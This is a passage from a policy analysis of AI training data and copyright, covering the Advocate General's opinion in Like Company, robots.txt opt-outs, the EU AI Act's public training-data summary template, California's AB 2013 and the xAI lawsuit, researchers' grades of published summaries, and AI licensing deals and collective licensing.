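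*EuGH-Gutachten* (Cornelißen, 2026) sets out Szpunar's conditions. Developers may not collect from obviously illegal sources, such as shadow libraries, or circumvent technical protection. They must also respect opt-outs, and Szpunar accepts both robots.txt and Google-Extended as valid. Even terms of service could be enough if current crawlers can reliably process them. Owners can check whether a developer respected their opt-outs by consulting the public summary that the AI Act requires, but this is a weak remedy because the template does not require a list of individual works or pages. *Governing Copyright Responsibly in the Era of Generative AI* describes the summary as owners' only routine source of information, because they cannot inspect a corpus themselves.

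Szpunar devotes a separate part of the opinion to whether EU law can protect copyright owners against training outside the Union. He considers this question hypothetical, like the others he discusses about training, and warns that some of his views on them are provisional. If the judges follow his advice, they will not decide whether Article 4 covers training or whether Recital 106 can apply to training in an American data centre.

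Advocate General Szpunar's opinion in *Like Company* does not bind the judges, who had begun to deliberate but had not decided the case by mid-November. Two more Hungarian cases on generative AI are pending, according to the Kluwer Copyright Blog's *First Reflections on AG Szpunar's Opinion in Like Company* (2026), so the court may get another chance to rule.

Szpunar was less favourable to Google on Gemini's answers. In his view, a chatbot may repeat the facts in a news article, but it can infringe if it bypassed a paywall to fetch the article, or if its answer follows the article's expression so closely that readers no longer need the original. He rejected Google's argument that publishers who put articles online for free have implicitly agreed to this use. Schrepel (2026), in *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*, objects that the opinion assumes publishers can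 bargain with Google, which no competition authority has found. Microsoft has already warned publishers that blocking grounding may make them less visible in its AI products.

### Should a developer name its crawler?

Longpre's audit found that, among the largest domains, sites holding about 26% of the text barred the crawlers of OpenAI, the company that had publicised its crawlers' names most prominently. The figure was about 13% for Anthropic's crawlers and 4% for Meta's. Some owners would have singled out OpenAI anyway because it was the most famous AI company. But an owner cannot bar a crawler by name without knowing the name, and many sites copy lists of names from one another without adding new ones.

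A developer that wants blocked pages can use an unnamed crawler, or one that looks like an ordinary browser. In August 2025 Cloudflare, which protects websites from unwanted traffic, accused the AI search company Perplexity of doing this. Cloudflare had created new sites that no search engine had indexed, and blocked all crawlers from them. Perplexity still answered questions about their contents. Perplexity denied the accusation and said that Cloudflare had confused its traffic with another company's. The dispute was about search, but the method would also work for collecting training data.

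Suppose the developer in the earlier example, which could license its 500,000 works for $200 million, instead uses a hidden crawler to copy them after their owners have opted out. It saves the $200 million but risks the maximum AI Act fine of $1.5 billion. Ignoring copyright damages, the fine deters it only if the chance of paying the full amount is above about 13%.

Large companies still mostly name their crawlers, because they sell to European businesses, many have signed the Code, and a network company or former employee could expose a secret crawler. Buying data from an outside scraper is safer for them than running a secret crawler, because the site's logs show the scraper's name and not the developer's. The opt-out rule therefore probably moves some collection from developers' own crawlers, which site owners can identify, to suppliers whose customers they cannot identify.

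The rule should make developers more open about using pages whose owners have not opted out. If Szpunar is right, the chance that such a use is unlawful (q in the earlier model) is close to zero in Europe, and so is the added legal cost of admitting it. The benefit is limited, because the crawl dates that owners most want would also reveal any opt-out the developer had ignored.

The rule also favours developers that crawled early. By December 2026 the regional news site has about 210,000 articles. A developer that copied the site just before the opt-out in August 2023 has 175,000 of them, or five-sixths, while a new company that respects robots.txt gets none. The early crawler's advantage shrinks as the news ages, but it lasts longer for fiction, reference works and old discussion threads, whose value depends less on the date. When owners opt out more quickly, an old crawl becomes more valuable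 and its holder gains less by describing it.

A developer that crawled the web early also has reason to want the law to apply opt-outs only to future collection, because its competitors would then have to license data it already has.

### Which signals should count, and should silence mean consent?

The Commission wants to publish a list of generally agreed opt-out methods that Code signatories would have to follow. It asked for views in early 2026 and planned two workshops. Participants disagreed at the first, in June, and the Commission delayed the second.

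In *Copyright & AI* (2026), Boniface de Champris gives the technology industry's case against making particular formats compulsory. He writes for the Disruptive Competition Project, which belongs to a trade association of technology companies. He argues that labels inside files are easy to alter, that software routinely strips them, and that they do not reliably show who owns a work. He also argues that developers would have to check every page for several overlapping signals, at a cost to European companies too. He thinks the Commission should leave the choice to standards bodies such as the IETF, and complains that it excluded technology trade associations from the workshops.

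He is right that an image can lose its label when somebody reposts it, but that leaves it no worse off than an image that never had one. Owners need a signal that follows the work, because robots.txt protects only the copy on a site they control. The flaw in labels is therefore more a reason to combine signals than to ignore them. The industry's preferred forum also moves slowly, and AI companies have already adopted a signal before it was finished when it suited them.

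Creative Commons' *Key Issues* (2026) supports a common standard for opt-outs and an EU registry of them. It says that crawlers ignore existing tools and that honest users struggle to find out whether a work has been opted out. A registry could identify works instead of web addresses, so it would cover reposted copies if developers could match them to their entries.

Many rightsholders reject the opt-out. Copyright normally requires anyone using a work to ask first, and they object to a novelist having to find every crawler and learn its name to keep a right she already has. Many authors have no website, some will never hear that the rule exists, and opting out after a model is trained does not undo the training. These rightsholders want an opt-in, under which developers could use a work only if its owner had agreed. Euronews reported a vote in this direction in March 2026, in *EU Parliament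 votes for 'permanent' fix for AI copyright*, but Parliament cannot change the directive without a proposal from the Commission.

In *The Battle for Data*, a Meta-funded policy brief, Biga (2026) defends the opt-out as a compromise that spares developers the cost of licensing every item and still lets owners who care refuse. He admits that no rule can give both sides everything, and that the opt-out works only if owners know which reservations are valid. He also argues that owners keep their rights over what a model produces. That is true, but it is little help to a writer whose style of work a model replaces without copying a sentence. The *Comment of the European Copyright Society on the request for preliminary ruling*, from a group of scholars, warns that a rash decision could push Europe towards a licensing economy that mainly serves multinationals from outside Europe, without ensuring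 that creators consent or get a fair share.

The Commission reopened the question on 29 September 2026. The Brussels Times' *EU probes copyright dilemmas from AI to live-event piracy in new consultation* (2026) reports that it invited rightsholders and AI companies, among others, to comment by 3 November, which was also the day of Szpunar's opinion. The European Commission's *Targeted consultation on a potential initiative for a better copyright environment* has a separate section on licensing and enforcement for generative AI, so the Commission is at least considering more than a list of file formats.

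Replacing the opt-out rule with an opt-in rule would make most unlicensed training in Europe plainly unlawful, when it is now probably lawful. Like any clear prohibition, the change would push developers to license data for new models and to hide what they had already copied, unless the new law clearly did not apply to past copying.

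## What have developers published when the law required disclosure?

A European copyright owner who wants to know whether a developer respected her opt-out must rely mainly on the public summary of training data that Article 53(1)(d) of the AI Act requires. California's Assembly Bill 2013 (AB 2013) has required a similar account since January 2026. Before these laws, each developer decided how much to publish, so the summaries help show how far a legal duty changes what developers disclose.

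### What the European template requires

Every provider of a general-purpose AI model in the EU has to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of its training content, even if it releases the model openly. The duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and providers have until August 2027 to publish summaries for older ones. In practice, what counts as sufficient depends on a form that the European Commission published nine days before the duty began, in its *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025).

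The provider first identifies itself and the model, and gives the date of the model's release in the EU. It then ticks a size band for each kind of data. The bands for text are less than 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, and more than 10 trillion. These are so wide that Llama 2's two trillion training tokens would fall in the same band as a corpus a thousand times smaller. The bands for images divide at 1 million and 1 billion images, and those for audio and video at 10,000 and 1 million hours. The provider also describes the types of content and the languages, and gives the month in which it last collected data.

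The longest part of the form covers sources, and the required detail depends on the source.

| Source | What the provider must publish |
|---|---|
| Free public datasets | Names of the large ones, with links where they exist, and a general description of the rest |
| Data licensed from rightsholders | Whether it has signed any licences, and for which kinds of data |
| Other private datasets | Names if they are already publicly known, otherwise a general description |
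| Pages crawled by or for the provider | Crawler names and behaviour, dates, types of site, and the top 10% of domains by amount of content |
| User data | Whether it trained on users' chats or on data from its other services, and which services |
| Synthetic data | Names of the models that generated it, if they are on the market |
| Anything else, such as scanned books | A description in prose |

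A public dataset is "large" if it makes up more than 3% of the public data of its kind in the corpus. Small and medium-sized companies can list the top 5% of domains or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. At the end of the form, providers describe how they respected opt-outs and removed illegal material.

The Commission set these levels of detail partly to protect trade secrets. It does not ask for the proportions in which a provider mixed its sources. It asks little about licensed data because the rightsholders already know about the contracts they signed. It also decided that a list of individual works would be more than a "summary".

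These allowances let providers omit details an author would want to know. At about 130,000 tokens a book, the 196,640 books in Books3 contain roughly 26 billion tokens. A provider whose public text datasets totalled more than about 850 billion tokens could therefore use Books3 without naming it. A provider that hires a company to scrape the web must list the top domains, but one that buys a private dataset the company has already compiled can describe it in general terms, unless the dataset is publicly known. Anthropic would report its millions of scanned books in the category for other sources, without listing titles.

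The list of domains is the most useful part for many rightsholders. The regional news site in the earlier example had about 175,000 articles when its owner opted out, and would almost certainly be in the top tenth of any crawl that included it, though a blog with 50 posts probably would not. The Commission recommends, but does not require, that providers tell owners on request whether they scraped a domain that is missing from the list.

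The AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models for the Commission, can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It may check that a provider has filled in the form correctly, but it will not check whether particular works were in the training data.

### What California requires

California's *Civil Code section 3111*, which AB 2013 created, requires developers to post a "high-level summary" of the datasets behind any generative AI system that they offer to Californians. The summary has to cover twelve topics:

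1. the sources or owners of the datasets;
2. how the data serves the system's purpose;
3. the number of data points, for which ranges and estimates are acceptable;
4. the types of data points;
5. whether the data includes material under copyright, trademark or patent, or is entirely in the public domain;
6. whether the developer bought or licensed it;
7. whether it includes personal information;
8. whether it includes aggregate consumer information;
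9. whether and why the developer cleaned or processed it;
10. when the developer collected it, and whether collection is continuing;
11. when the developer first used it;
12. whether the developer used synthetic data.

According to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026), from the newsletter Popular AI, the law covers systems released since 1 January 2022, including free ones. It exempts some security, aviation and defence systems but has no general exemption for small companies or open models.

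The law does not define "high-level", and there is no official form, so a developer could name every dataset or just write "the internet" and defend either answer as a high-level account of its sources. Shen and colleagues note that California's privacy notices also lacked a standard format, and critics called them "functionally useless".

The law firm Goodwin (2026) observed that many developers seemed to be waiting to see what OpenAI and Anthropic would post, and would probably model their own statements on it. This is sensible when nobody knows how much detail the state will demand, but it means that two companies facing many copyright suits set the standard for everyone else.

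Inflection AI's *Training Data Transparency Statement* (2025) covers the required topics in order but reveals very little. Under sources and owners, the company lists "publicly accessible, licensed, and proprietary datasets", which would describe almost any commercial corpus. To explain the data's purpose, it writes that the data furthers its mission of building models that combine emotional intelligence with IQ.

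### X.AI v. Bonta

At the end of 2025 xAI, which develops the Grok models, sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to stop the state enforcing AB 2013 against it. The company argues that the law is unconstitutional because making it publish trade secrets would amount to the government taking its property without compensation, because compelling it to speak about how it builds Grok violates the First Amendment, and because the law is too vague for a company to know what it must disclose. In its reply brief to the appeals court, xAI added that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals what data to collect.

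xAI's speech claim depends largely on which test the courts apply. xAI wants strict scrutiny, under which the state must show a compelling interest and a law closely fitted to it. California treats the summaries as factual statements about a product, which courts review more leniently. It argues that they help people compare systems and judge where biases might come from, and that xAI has not identified a specific secret it would have to reveal. The state told the appeals court that the law advances "an important governmental interest", according to Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*.

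On 4 March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case continued. He treated the disclosures as probably commercial speech and applied intermediate scrutiny, a less demanding test than xAI wanted. He found that the company had not shown it was likely to win. xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, which heard argument on 18 November. Judge Danielle Forrest asked the state's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. The court had not ruled by 28 November. Its decision will settle only whether xAI gets temporary relief, and xAI must comply in the meantime.

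California has defended the law partly by stressing how little detail it requires. This argument helps the state against the trade secret claim, but if the state later sues a developer for publishing a vague summary, the developer can cite the same argument in its defense.

xAI has a weakness of its own, because it has already published a Californian disclosure that lists broad groups such as public internet data and third-party material. It has also published European summaries for at least two Grok models. It can reply that it fears what the state might demand next, which is why the vagueness claim matters.

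### From five summaries to eighty

In Europe, a disclosure duty without penalties had almost no effect on what the leading developers published. OpenAI released GPT-5 five days after the duty began, and Google released Gemini 3 that November. *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency*, a review by the think tank Open Future, found that both companies published only very brief descriptions of their data, much as they had for earlier models, and that Mistral's account also fell far short of the template.

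In January 2026, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, researchers at Trinity College Dublin and Mozilla, searched for public summaries and assessed five documents in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (2026). Four were summaries for models from Hugging Face, the Swiss Apertus project, the Polish project SpeakLeash and the image company Bria AI. The fifth was an unlabelled file about Microsoft's Phi-4 whose structure resembled the template. They found no summaries from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI or xAI. Google and OpenAI told the news site Euractiv that they were still working to understand the requirements.

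The AI Office gained the power to fine providers on 2 August 2026. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) is dated 29 July, and OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) is dated 30 July. The Commission's notice says a summary should appear no later than the model, but OpenAI had released GPT-5.2 in December 2025.

By 7 August, the AI Accountability Lab in Dublin had found 39 public summaries and thought 20 more were missing (*Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, 2026). By early December, its running scoreboard, *GPAI Training Transparency*, listed 80 summaries and 46 models without one.

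The jump from five to 39 probably reflects the approaching fines, since silence had cost a provider almost nothing in the first year.

The later growth is harder to interpret, because the researchers were also searching more thoroughly. Microsoft accounts for 20 of the 80 summaries, many of them for small models from 2025 or earlier that do not need one until August 2027. The number of missing summaries also grew. Among models that had a summary or that the researchers thought should have one, the share with a summary fell from about 66% in August to 63% in December.

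Their list of missing summaries is preliminary, and some of the gaps may be lawful because a provider can use one summary for several models if the content would be identical. The researchers were unsure, for example, whether OpenAI's summary for GPT-5.6 Luna could also serve for GPT-5.6 Sol. Google has 14 models on the list, Anthropic six and OpenAI four. IBM also has four, which is surprising because it had the highest score in the Transparency Index.

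### How the researchers graded the summaries

Blankvoort and colleagues divided the template into 242 checks, such as whether a provider had given a contact address. They scored each check as sufficient (1), partly sufficient (0.5) or insufficient (0), and gave more weight to the questions they considered more important. Checks on clarity, completeness, consistency and correctness made up a transparency score, and checks on accessibility and comprehension made up a usefulness score. The researchers averaged the results for each section of the document, then converted the two totals into letter grades.

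| Provider | Model | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pleias | Baguettotron and Monad | A+ | A+ |
| Swiss AI Initiative | Apertus | A | A+ |
| Nvidia | Nemotron 3 and 3.5 | B | C+ |
| Adobe | Firefly | C+ | B+ |
| Google | Gemini 3 Pro | C+ | C |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | C+ | D+ |
| xAI | Grok 4.5 | C | C |
| Anthropic | Claude Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 | C | D+ |
| Meta | Muse Spark | C | D+ |
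| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V4 | D+ | D+ |
| Microsoft | Phi-4 | D | F |

On disclosure, Pleias, a small French company, and the Swiss universities behind Apertus are far ahead of companies with thousands of times their budgets, so cost cannot be what stops the large developers. Both trained on open collections, so they had little to fear from describing their data. Bria AI trains only on licensed images and also scored well, partly because the template requires little information about licensed data. A photographer could not learn from Bria's summary that her agency had sold it her pictures.

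In August the researchers gave most summaries a C for transparency and between C- and D for usefulness. They had trouble finding the documents. OpenAI, for instance, linked its summaries from a general help page on the AI Act, not from its model documentation. Most providers named Common Crawl without giving the version, so nobody could look up which pages it contained. Mistral did not name its crawler, so site owners could not write a robots.txt rule for it. No provider had listed the websites it crawled, though the template explicitly requires it.

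Some of the wording would be hard to prove false. Anthropic wrote that "some data was collected" up to a certain date, and Microsoft wrote that it "may" use certain filters against illegal content. In the Phi-4 file, Microsoft answered one question about its data by saying it follows all relevant privacy laws.

The grades depend partly on the researchers' own judgement, because they chose the weights and counted the template's optional fields as if they were compulsory, to reward providers for going beyond the minimum. A C therefore does not prove that a summary breaks the law. One researcher scored each document and then reviewed the result with another, which is less rigorous than two people scoring separately. The researchers also had no access to commercial providers' training data and could judge only the documents, so a polished but false summary might earn a high grade.

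### What an owner could learn from OpenAI's statements

The owner of the regional news site might begin with OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111*, which lists publicly available data, data from partners, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data, and refers to datasets with "trillions of tokens". According to Popular AI, OpenAI also dates the start of its data collection to around 2018. She can tell from that date that OpenAI was collecting data for about five years before it announced the name of the crawler she blocked.

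She could have guessed most of the rest. The statement covers OpenAI's systems as a group, so she cannot tell which models, if any, were trained on her articles. Data from partners might include the feed of a news agency that distributes some of her articles, but she cannot tell from this description. The law's fifth topic is whether the datasets include any copyrighted material. The answer is yes for nearly every large corpus, so it doesn't show whether her own site was included.

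OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), dated 2 September, lists OpenAI Ireland in Dublin as the legal entity to write to. OpenAI also states that Astra is not a modification or fine-tune of an earlier model, so under the template's rules the summary must cover the model's training from the beginning. A summary for a fine-tuned version could cover only the added data and refer to an earlier document for the rest.

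But OpenAI applies the same information to all later releases in the model's lifecycle. Providers must update a summary every six months if further training requires it, or sooner if the change is significant. If OpenAI trained a later version on newly crawled articles, their owner would have to rely on OpenAI to decide whether the change was large enough for a new summary.

A site owner most needs the list of crawled domains. If OpenAI had published one, she could probably have checked whether her site was on it and compared the answer with her opt-out. The AI Accountability Lab gave the section on crawled data in OpenAI's GPT-5.5 summary 73% for transparency but 24% for usefulness. OpenAI answered many of the questions in that section, but its answers didn't help an owner act.

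She would learn more about Apertus, a model that hardly anyone accuses of copying, because its developers named their public datasets. She could download those and search them for her own address.

### How the AI Office has started to enforce the rules

On 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained its powers, the AI Office sent providers its first formal requests for information. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, describes the Office's approach before then as very cooperative.

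Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the Commission asked more than 30 companies to explain how they comply with European copyright rules. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, said the Commission had chosen developers that had not published the training data form or had not answered informal questions about copyright. She did not name them. A company that ignores such a request can expect a second one, and then a fine. The Office was still investigating the summaries in early December.

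Besides asking questions, the Office can evaluate a model, order a provider to correct its conduct, and have a model withdrawn from the market, as 高 (2026) explains in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*. It has also opened a complaint channel that anyone can use, so the owner of the news site could report that a provider has left out its domain list. A former employee who knows that a summary is false could report it through a separate, confidential channel for whistleblowers.

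Time limits on fines matter too, because it may take years to find out what a corpus contained. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) reports that a draft procedure would give the Office five years to impose a fine. Any of six investigative steps would restart that period, up to a maximum of ten years. Meta's internal messages about Library Genesis became public about two years after its staff wrote them, well within either limit. A developer that conceals a dataset today therefore has to consider what a lawsuit might reveal by the early 2030s.

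### Why critics doubt disclosure mandates

Shen and colleagues call the main mistakes in these laws the "three disclosure fallacies". One is a specification gap, where the information a law requires does not match its purpose. An author who wants to enforce her copyright needs to be able to submit her book and learn whether it was in the corpus, which Shen and colleagues call membership access. Neither the EU nor California requires developers to provide this. Developers have resisted it. In December 2025, an OpenAI representative urged California's lawmakers not to make developers tell copyright holders whether their works were in the training data (Wu, 2025, *OpenAI Urges Lawmakers to Drop Copyright Focus*). The lawmakers were already considering *Assembly Bill No. 412* (California Legislature, 2025), which would let copyright owners sue developers that failed to answer their requests.

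The enforcement gap is the difference between what companies must disclose and what anyone checks. Shen and colleagues illustrate it with American food labels, which inspired many proposals for AI transparency. When the Food and Drug Administration tested random products in 1994, 48% misstated their vitamin A or C content. The agency later stopped these checks, and between 1998 and 2008 it obtained only two court injunctions over misleading labels. A laboratory can check a food label by testing the food, but the AI Office would need a provider's records to find out whether its summary is accurate.

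There is also an impact gap, because even an accurate disclosure may not change what developers do or what the public understands. The EU has done more than California to close the enforcement gap, with a standard form, a dedicated regulator and large fines. It has done less about the specification gap, because even a perfectly completed form would not tell most authors whether a developer used their books.

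Buick (2025), in *Copyright and AI training data*, argues that disclosure can only help people enforce the rights they already have. He therefore concludes that the training data summaries required by the AI Act, which exist largely to help copyright owners enforce their opt-outs, will do little for individual creators because the opt-out itself works badly.

Buick wrote before the Commission published its template, but the summaries so far support his argument. It is weaker where owners opted out in time or a developer used pirated copies, because the EU's mining exception covers neither case. The main difficulty for those owners is that the summaries leave out the facts they need.

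He also cites a newspaper report that many AI companies kept no internal records of their training data, for fear that the records would become evidence against them. Under the Commission's rules, a provider that cannot find information about a model released before August 2025 despite its best efforts can state and justify the gap. The rules make no such allowance for newer models, so a developer that wants to keep selling in Europe now has a reason to record where its data comes from.

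Orr (2026) argues in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* that even a full list of a dataset's contents would not explain why they were included. Outsiders do not know how crawlers choose which pages to fetch first, and those choices can favour older, well-connected English-language sites. Documentation written afterwards also tends to present messy decisions as an orderly process, so readers cannot see that the developer could have chosen differently.

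A developer's reasons also matter legally. Meta's messages about Library Genesis were damaging because they showed what its staff knew and why they went ahead. The authors suing Meta got those messages through discovery, and a disclosure law seems unlikely to produce anything similar. A developer that had to publish its reasons would write them with its lawyers, and might stop its engineers from writing down the real ones.

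### What a vague summary is still good for

Even a poor summary puts a company's account of its data on record, with a date and version number. The template asks for links to earlier versions, so readers can see when the account changes. In *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) criticise the template but call the mandate the best chance for now to learn what goes into the leading models.

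The summary also makes it riskier to hide a dataset than it used to be. In 2020 OpenAI could disguise its two book collections without breaking any disclosure law. If a provider in Europe hid a large public dataset in the same way today, it would be misleading a regulator. A rightsholder who later found the dataset's real name in discovery could report the provider to the AI Office and use the summary in her own case as evidence that the company had tried to conceal what it did.

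Outsiders can check only statements that could turn out to be false, so the most useful fields are those that require a name, a date, or a yes or no. If a provider declares that its crawler obeys robots.txt and was active from March 2024 to June 2026, the owner of a news site can compare that with her server logs. If it ticks "no" for training on users' conversations, an employee can contradict it. No log or leaked email could disprove a statement that a company "may" filter its data. Hedged language therefore protects a developer much as silence did, and the AI Office could remove much of that protection by rejecting forms that do not answer the question.

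## Where do developers get data when scraping becomes risky?

Under the European template, developers must disclose much more detail about crawled pages than about data they license, collect from their users or generate with another model. The other sources also carry less copyright risk than scraping, so a developer that moves to them can reduce its liability and publish less about its corpus.

### What developers pay for

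Companies seldom publish the price of a licence, so most of the prices below come from press reports.

| Parties | Date and length | Reported price | What the licence covers | Exclusive? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News Corp and OpenAI | May 2024, five years | Over $250 million, partly in credits | Showing articles in answers and improving OpenAI's products | None reported |
| *The New York Times* and Amazon | May 2025, several years | $20–25 million a year | Training, and short excerpts in products such as Alexa | None reported |
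| HarperCollins and Microsoft | November 2024, three years | $5,000 a title, half to the author | Training on selected non-fiction | None reported |
| Universal with Udio, and Warner with Udio and Suno | Autumn 2025, length undisclosed | Undisclosed | Settling lawsuits and building licensed music models | None reported |
| Disney and OpenAI | December 2025, three years | Disney was to invest $1 billion in OpenAI | Disney characters in generated video, reportedly without training | First year only |
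| Shutterstock and OpenAI | July 2023, six years | Undisclosed | Training on images, video and music | No |
| Reddit and Google | Early 2024, length undisclosed | About $60 million a year | Live access to posts, and training | No |

Disney's deal with OpenAI was unusual because Disney was both the rightsholder and the investor. Quartz, a business news site, lists it among the cases where companies chose not to wait for court rulings. The deal did not last long, because OpenAI closed its Sora video generator in March 2026.

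Most owners want to sell the same material more than once. *Condé Nast strikes AI licensing deal with Meta* (Davies, 2026) reports a multi-year agreement between Meta and Condé Nast, the publisher of *Vogue* and *The New Yorker*. Condé Nast had already signed with OpenAI and Amazon. A developer would have to pay extra for exclusive rights, and would gain little from them if its rivals had already scraped the archive.

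Microsoft offered $5,000 per title for three years' use of HarperCollins books, whereas Anthropic paid about $3,100 per work to settle claims that it had pirated books. The settlement gave Anthropic no right to use the books in future, but developers still have little reason to ask permission first. A second-hand copy at $20 is cheaper than either, and under Judge Alsup's ruling a developer that buys one can legally train on it.

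Training is also becoming a smaller part of what publishers sell. Rob Kelly, who has logged 99 AI licensing deals, explains why in The Media Copilot's *What 99 AI licensing deals reveal about the future of publishing* (2026). One likely reason is that a developer that copied an archive years ago gains little from a second copy but still needs today's news for its chatbot. Anthropic relied on fair use for years while its rivals paid publishers. *Anthropic Just Paid a News Publisher for the First Time* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that the company's first such payment went to the Associated Press in November 2026. The deal came to light just after the US midterm elections, which suggests that Anthropic wanted current results more than old articles.

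This shift makes licences less informative about training data. The public can learn from a live-retrieval deal which articles a chatbot may look up while answering a question, but nothing about the model's training data.

### What a deal reveals, and to whom

In 2023, the Associated Press and OpenAI announced that OpenAI had licensed part of AP's text archive, with material going back to 1985. They did not disclose the price, the number of articles or the models that OpenAI trained on them.

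Some deals become public by accident. Condé Nast's former chief executive, Roger Lynch, disclosed the company's agreement with Meta. HarperCollins had to ask its authors for permission, and one of them, Daniel Kibblesmith, posted his offer online. HarperCollins did not name the buyer, which Bloomberg later identified as Microsoft. Deals that need thousands of individual permissions are harder to keep secret than deals with one owner, because more people know about them.

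Confidentiality clauses usually stop licensors from sharing what they learn from usage reports or audits, even with other publishers negotiating with the same developer. The AI Act's template doesn't provide this information either, because it requires little detail about licences.

A licence can also settle a lawsuit. Tobitt (2026), in *Who's suing AI and who's signing*, reports that the Brazilian newspaper *Folha* ended its case against OpenAI with a commercial deal. The music companies made similar deals with Udio and Suno. The owner normally gives up its past claims and the developer pays for future use, often without admitting wrongdoing. Settling also stops discovery, which helps keep the developer's internal records private. If Meta had signed with the authors suing it before they obtained its messages about Library Genesis, the public would probably never have seen those messages.

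### Collective licences and paid crawling

One-to-one deals are impractical for a site like the regional news publisher in the earlier example, because negotiating could cost more than the licence. Under a collective licence, many owners authorise one body to sell their rights together and divide the money among them. Musicians have licensed radio stations this way for a century. In the United States, the two largest music collectives operate under court supervision because competitors that set a price together can break competition law.

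Yahoo became the first customer of the Internet Licensing Collective, a new body for online publishers, under a licence that covers AI search (Guaglione, 2026, *Yahoo becomes first licensee of 'Spotify-like' collective AI content licensing model*). Each publisher's share of the money depends on how much of its content an AI product uses, whether the product retrieves or displays the content, and whether it credits the source, according to the article as quoted by Deck (2026, *Yahoo becomes first licensee of "Spotify-like" collective AI content licensing model*). Using an article to check a fact may earn the publisher less than other uses.

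Suppose, for illustration, that a display earns three points and a fact check earns one, and that all publishers together earn 10 million points from a $1 million pool. If an AI product displays the regional site's articles 1,000 times and checks facts against them 2,000 times, the site earns 5,000 points, or $500. To calculate this, the collective needs to know which pages the product used and how. Publishers could therefore learn more about an AI search engine's sources than the public does.

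The same calculation isn't possible for training, because a trained model has no record of which articles shaped an answer, whereas a search engine can record each page it fetches. A collective licence for training therefore has to use a cruder measure, such as a flat fee per work or a share of revenue. GEMA, the German music rights society, proposed in 2024 that developers of music models pay 30% of their net income.

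Paid crawling lets each site set its own price. In July 2025 Cloudflare began testing a system in which a crawler that requests a page receives the standard web code for "payment required", along with a price. If the crawler accepts the price, it repeats the request and gets the page. Cloudflare then bills the crawler's operator and pays the site. Really Simple Licensing, a format that Reddit, Yahoo and other publishers backed that September, lets a site link from its robots.txt file to its licensing terms, which can include a fee for each crawl or for each AI answer that uses its content.

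If the regional site charged one cent a page, a developer would pay $2,100 to copy all 210,000 articles. That would not change the owner's finances, but the payment records would show her which company took which pages, and when. She could not learn this much from any of the leading developers' public summaries. The records would not include crawlers that hide their identity or developers that took her articles from Common Crawl.

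Publishers are also trying to agree on common terms for how AI companies use and pay for news. The SPUR coalition, which is writing these standards, added more than 40 members in October 2026, including *The New York Times* and *The Economist* (Stanciuc, 2026, *NYT, AFP and Economist join SPUR coalition on AI use of news*).

### How one developer's licence weakens another's defence

Under the reasoning of the *Texaco* case, each licensing deal helps rightsholders prove that developers who copy without paying harm a market for licences. Alsup and Chhabria rejected this argument as applied to training, but Bibas accepted it for ROSS's copying. In June 2026, *AI Licensing Isn't the Enemy of AI Innovation, It's the Backbone* (Kupferschmid, 2026) put the number of copyright suits against AI companies at over 100. Most of them depend on fair use, so many plaintiffs could use the evidence.

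The formula from the earlier model gives a rough estimate of the cost. Suppose ten developers have each copied the 500,000 works without disclosing it, and each faces a 20% chance that owners will sue and prove the copying, with $1.5 billion at stake. If one of them signs a prominent training licence, and this raises the chance that a court finds such copying unlawful from 0.30 to 0.32, each developer's expected liability rises by 0.2 × 0.02 × $1.5 billion, or $6 million. The developer that signed will consider its own $6 million if its lawyers are as cautious as the Meta manager who warned against licensing even one book, but it has no reason to consider the $54 million added to the other nine. A company with a fully licensed corpus bears none of this cost and may be glad to impose it on its competitors.

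Publishers have the opposite problem, because an owner that refuses a cheap licence and holds out for a good price improves the evidence for other owners at its own expense.

Developers argue that counting lost licence fees as harm is circular, since nobody owes a fee for a use that the law already permits. The New York appeals court that decided *Texaco* gave this argument some support in 2006, when the owner of Grateful Dead concert posters sued the publisher of an illustrated history of the band. The court held that owners cannot prevent a transformative use by starting to sell licences for it. Judge Stein has to follow both decisions in the OpenAI cases, so much depends on whether he finds training transformative. If he does, lost training fees may count for little, however many licensing deals the publishers have signed.

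Developers also say that buying a licence does not amount to admitting they needed one. The Supreme Court took this view in 1994 in a case about the rap group 2 Live Crew, which recorded a parody of a Roy Orbison song after being refused permission to use it. The justices did not hold the request against the group, which may have asked only to avoid a lawsuit.

Another answer is that the fees pay for something other than permission to train, such as a live feed, the right to display articles or the end of a lawsuit. This is persuasive for deals like Yahoo's, which cover search. It is less persuasive for the *Times*'s agreement with Amazon, which expressly includes training, and least persuasive for HarperCollins, which sold little except the right to train.

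Finally, developers argue that no market could supply everything they need. The U.S. Copyright Office partly agrees. It thinks available licences count against unlicensed training, but that there may be no market to harm where the obstacles to licensing are insurmountable. Collective licences and paid crawling are meant to remove those obstacles, so their success would weaken developers' argument. A clear ruling for developers could remove the incentive to strike deals, as Quartz points out, so the courts may determine whether the market they are assessing survives.

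### Can a company train on its users' chats and posts?

Terms of service usually give a company the copyright permission it needs to use its customers' own words, but not other people's words that customers paste in. If a reader pastes one of the regional site's articles into a chatbot, the developer receives a copy that the reader had no right to license. The site's robots.txt file doesn't prevent this because it only applies to crawlers.

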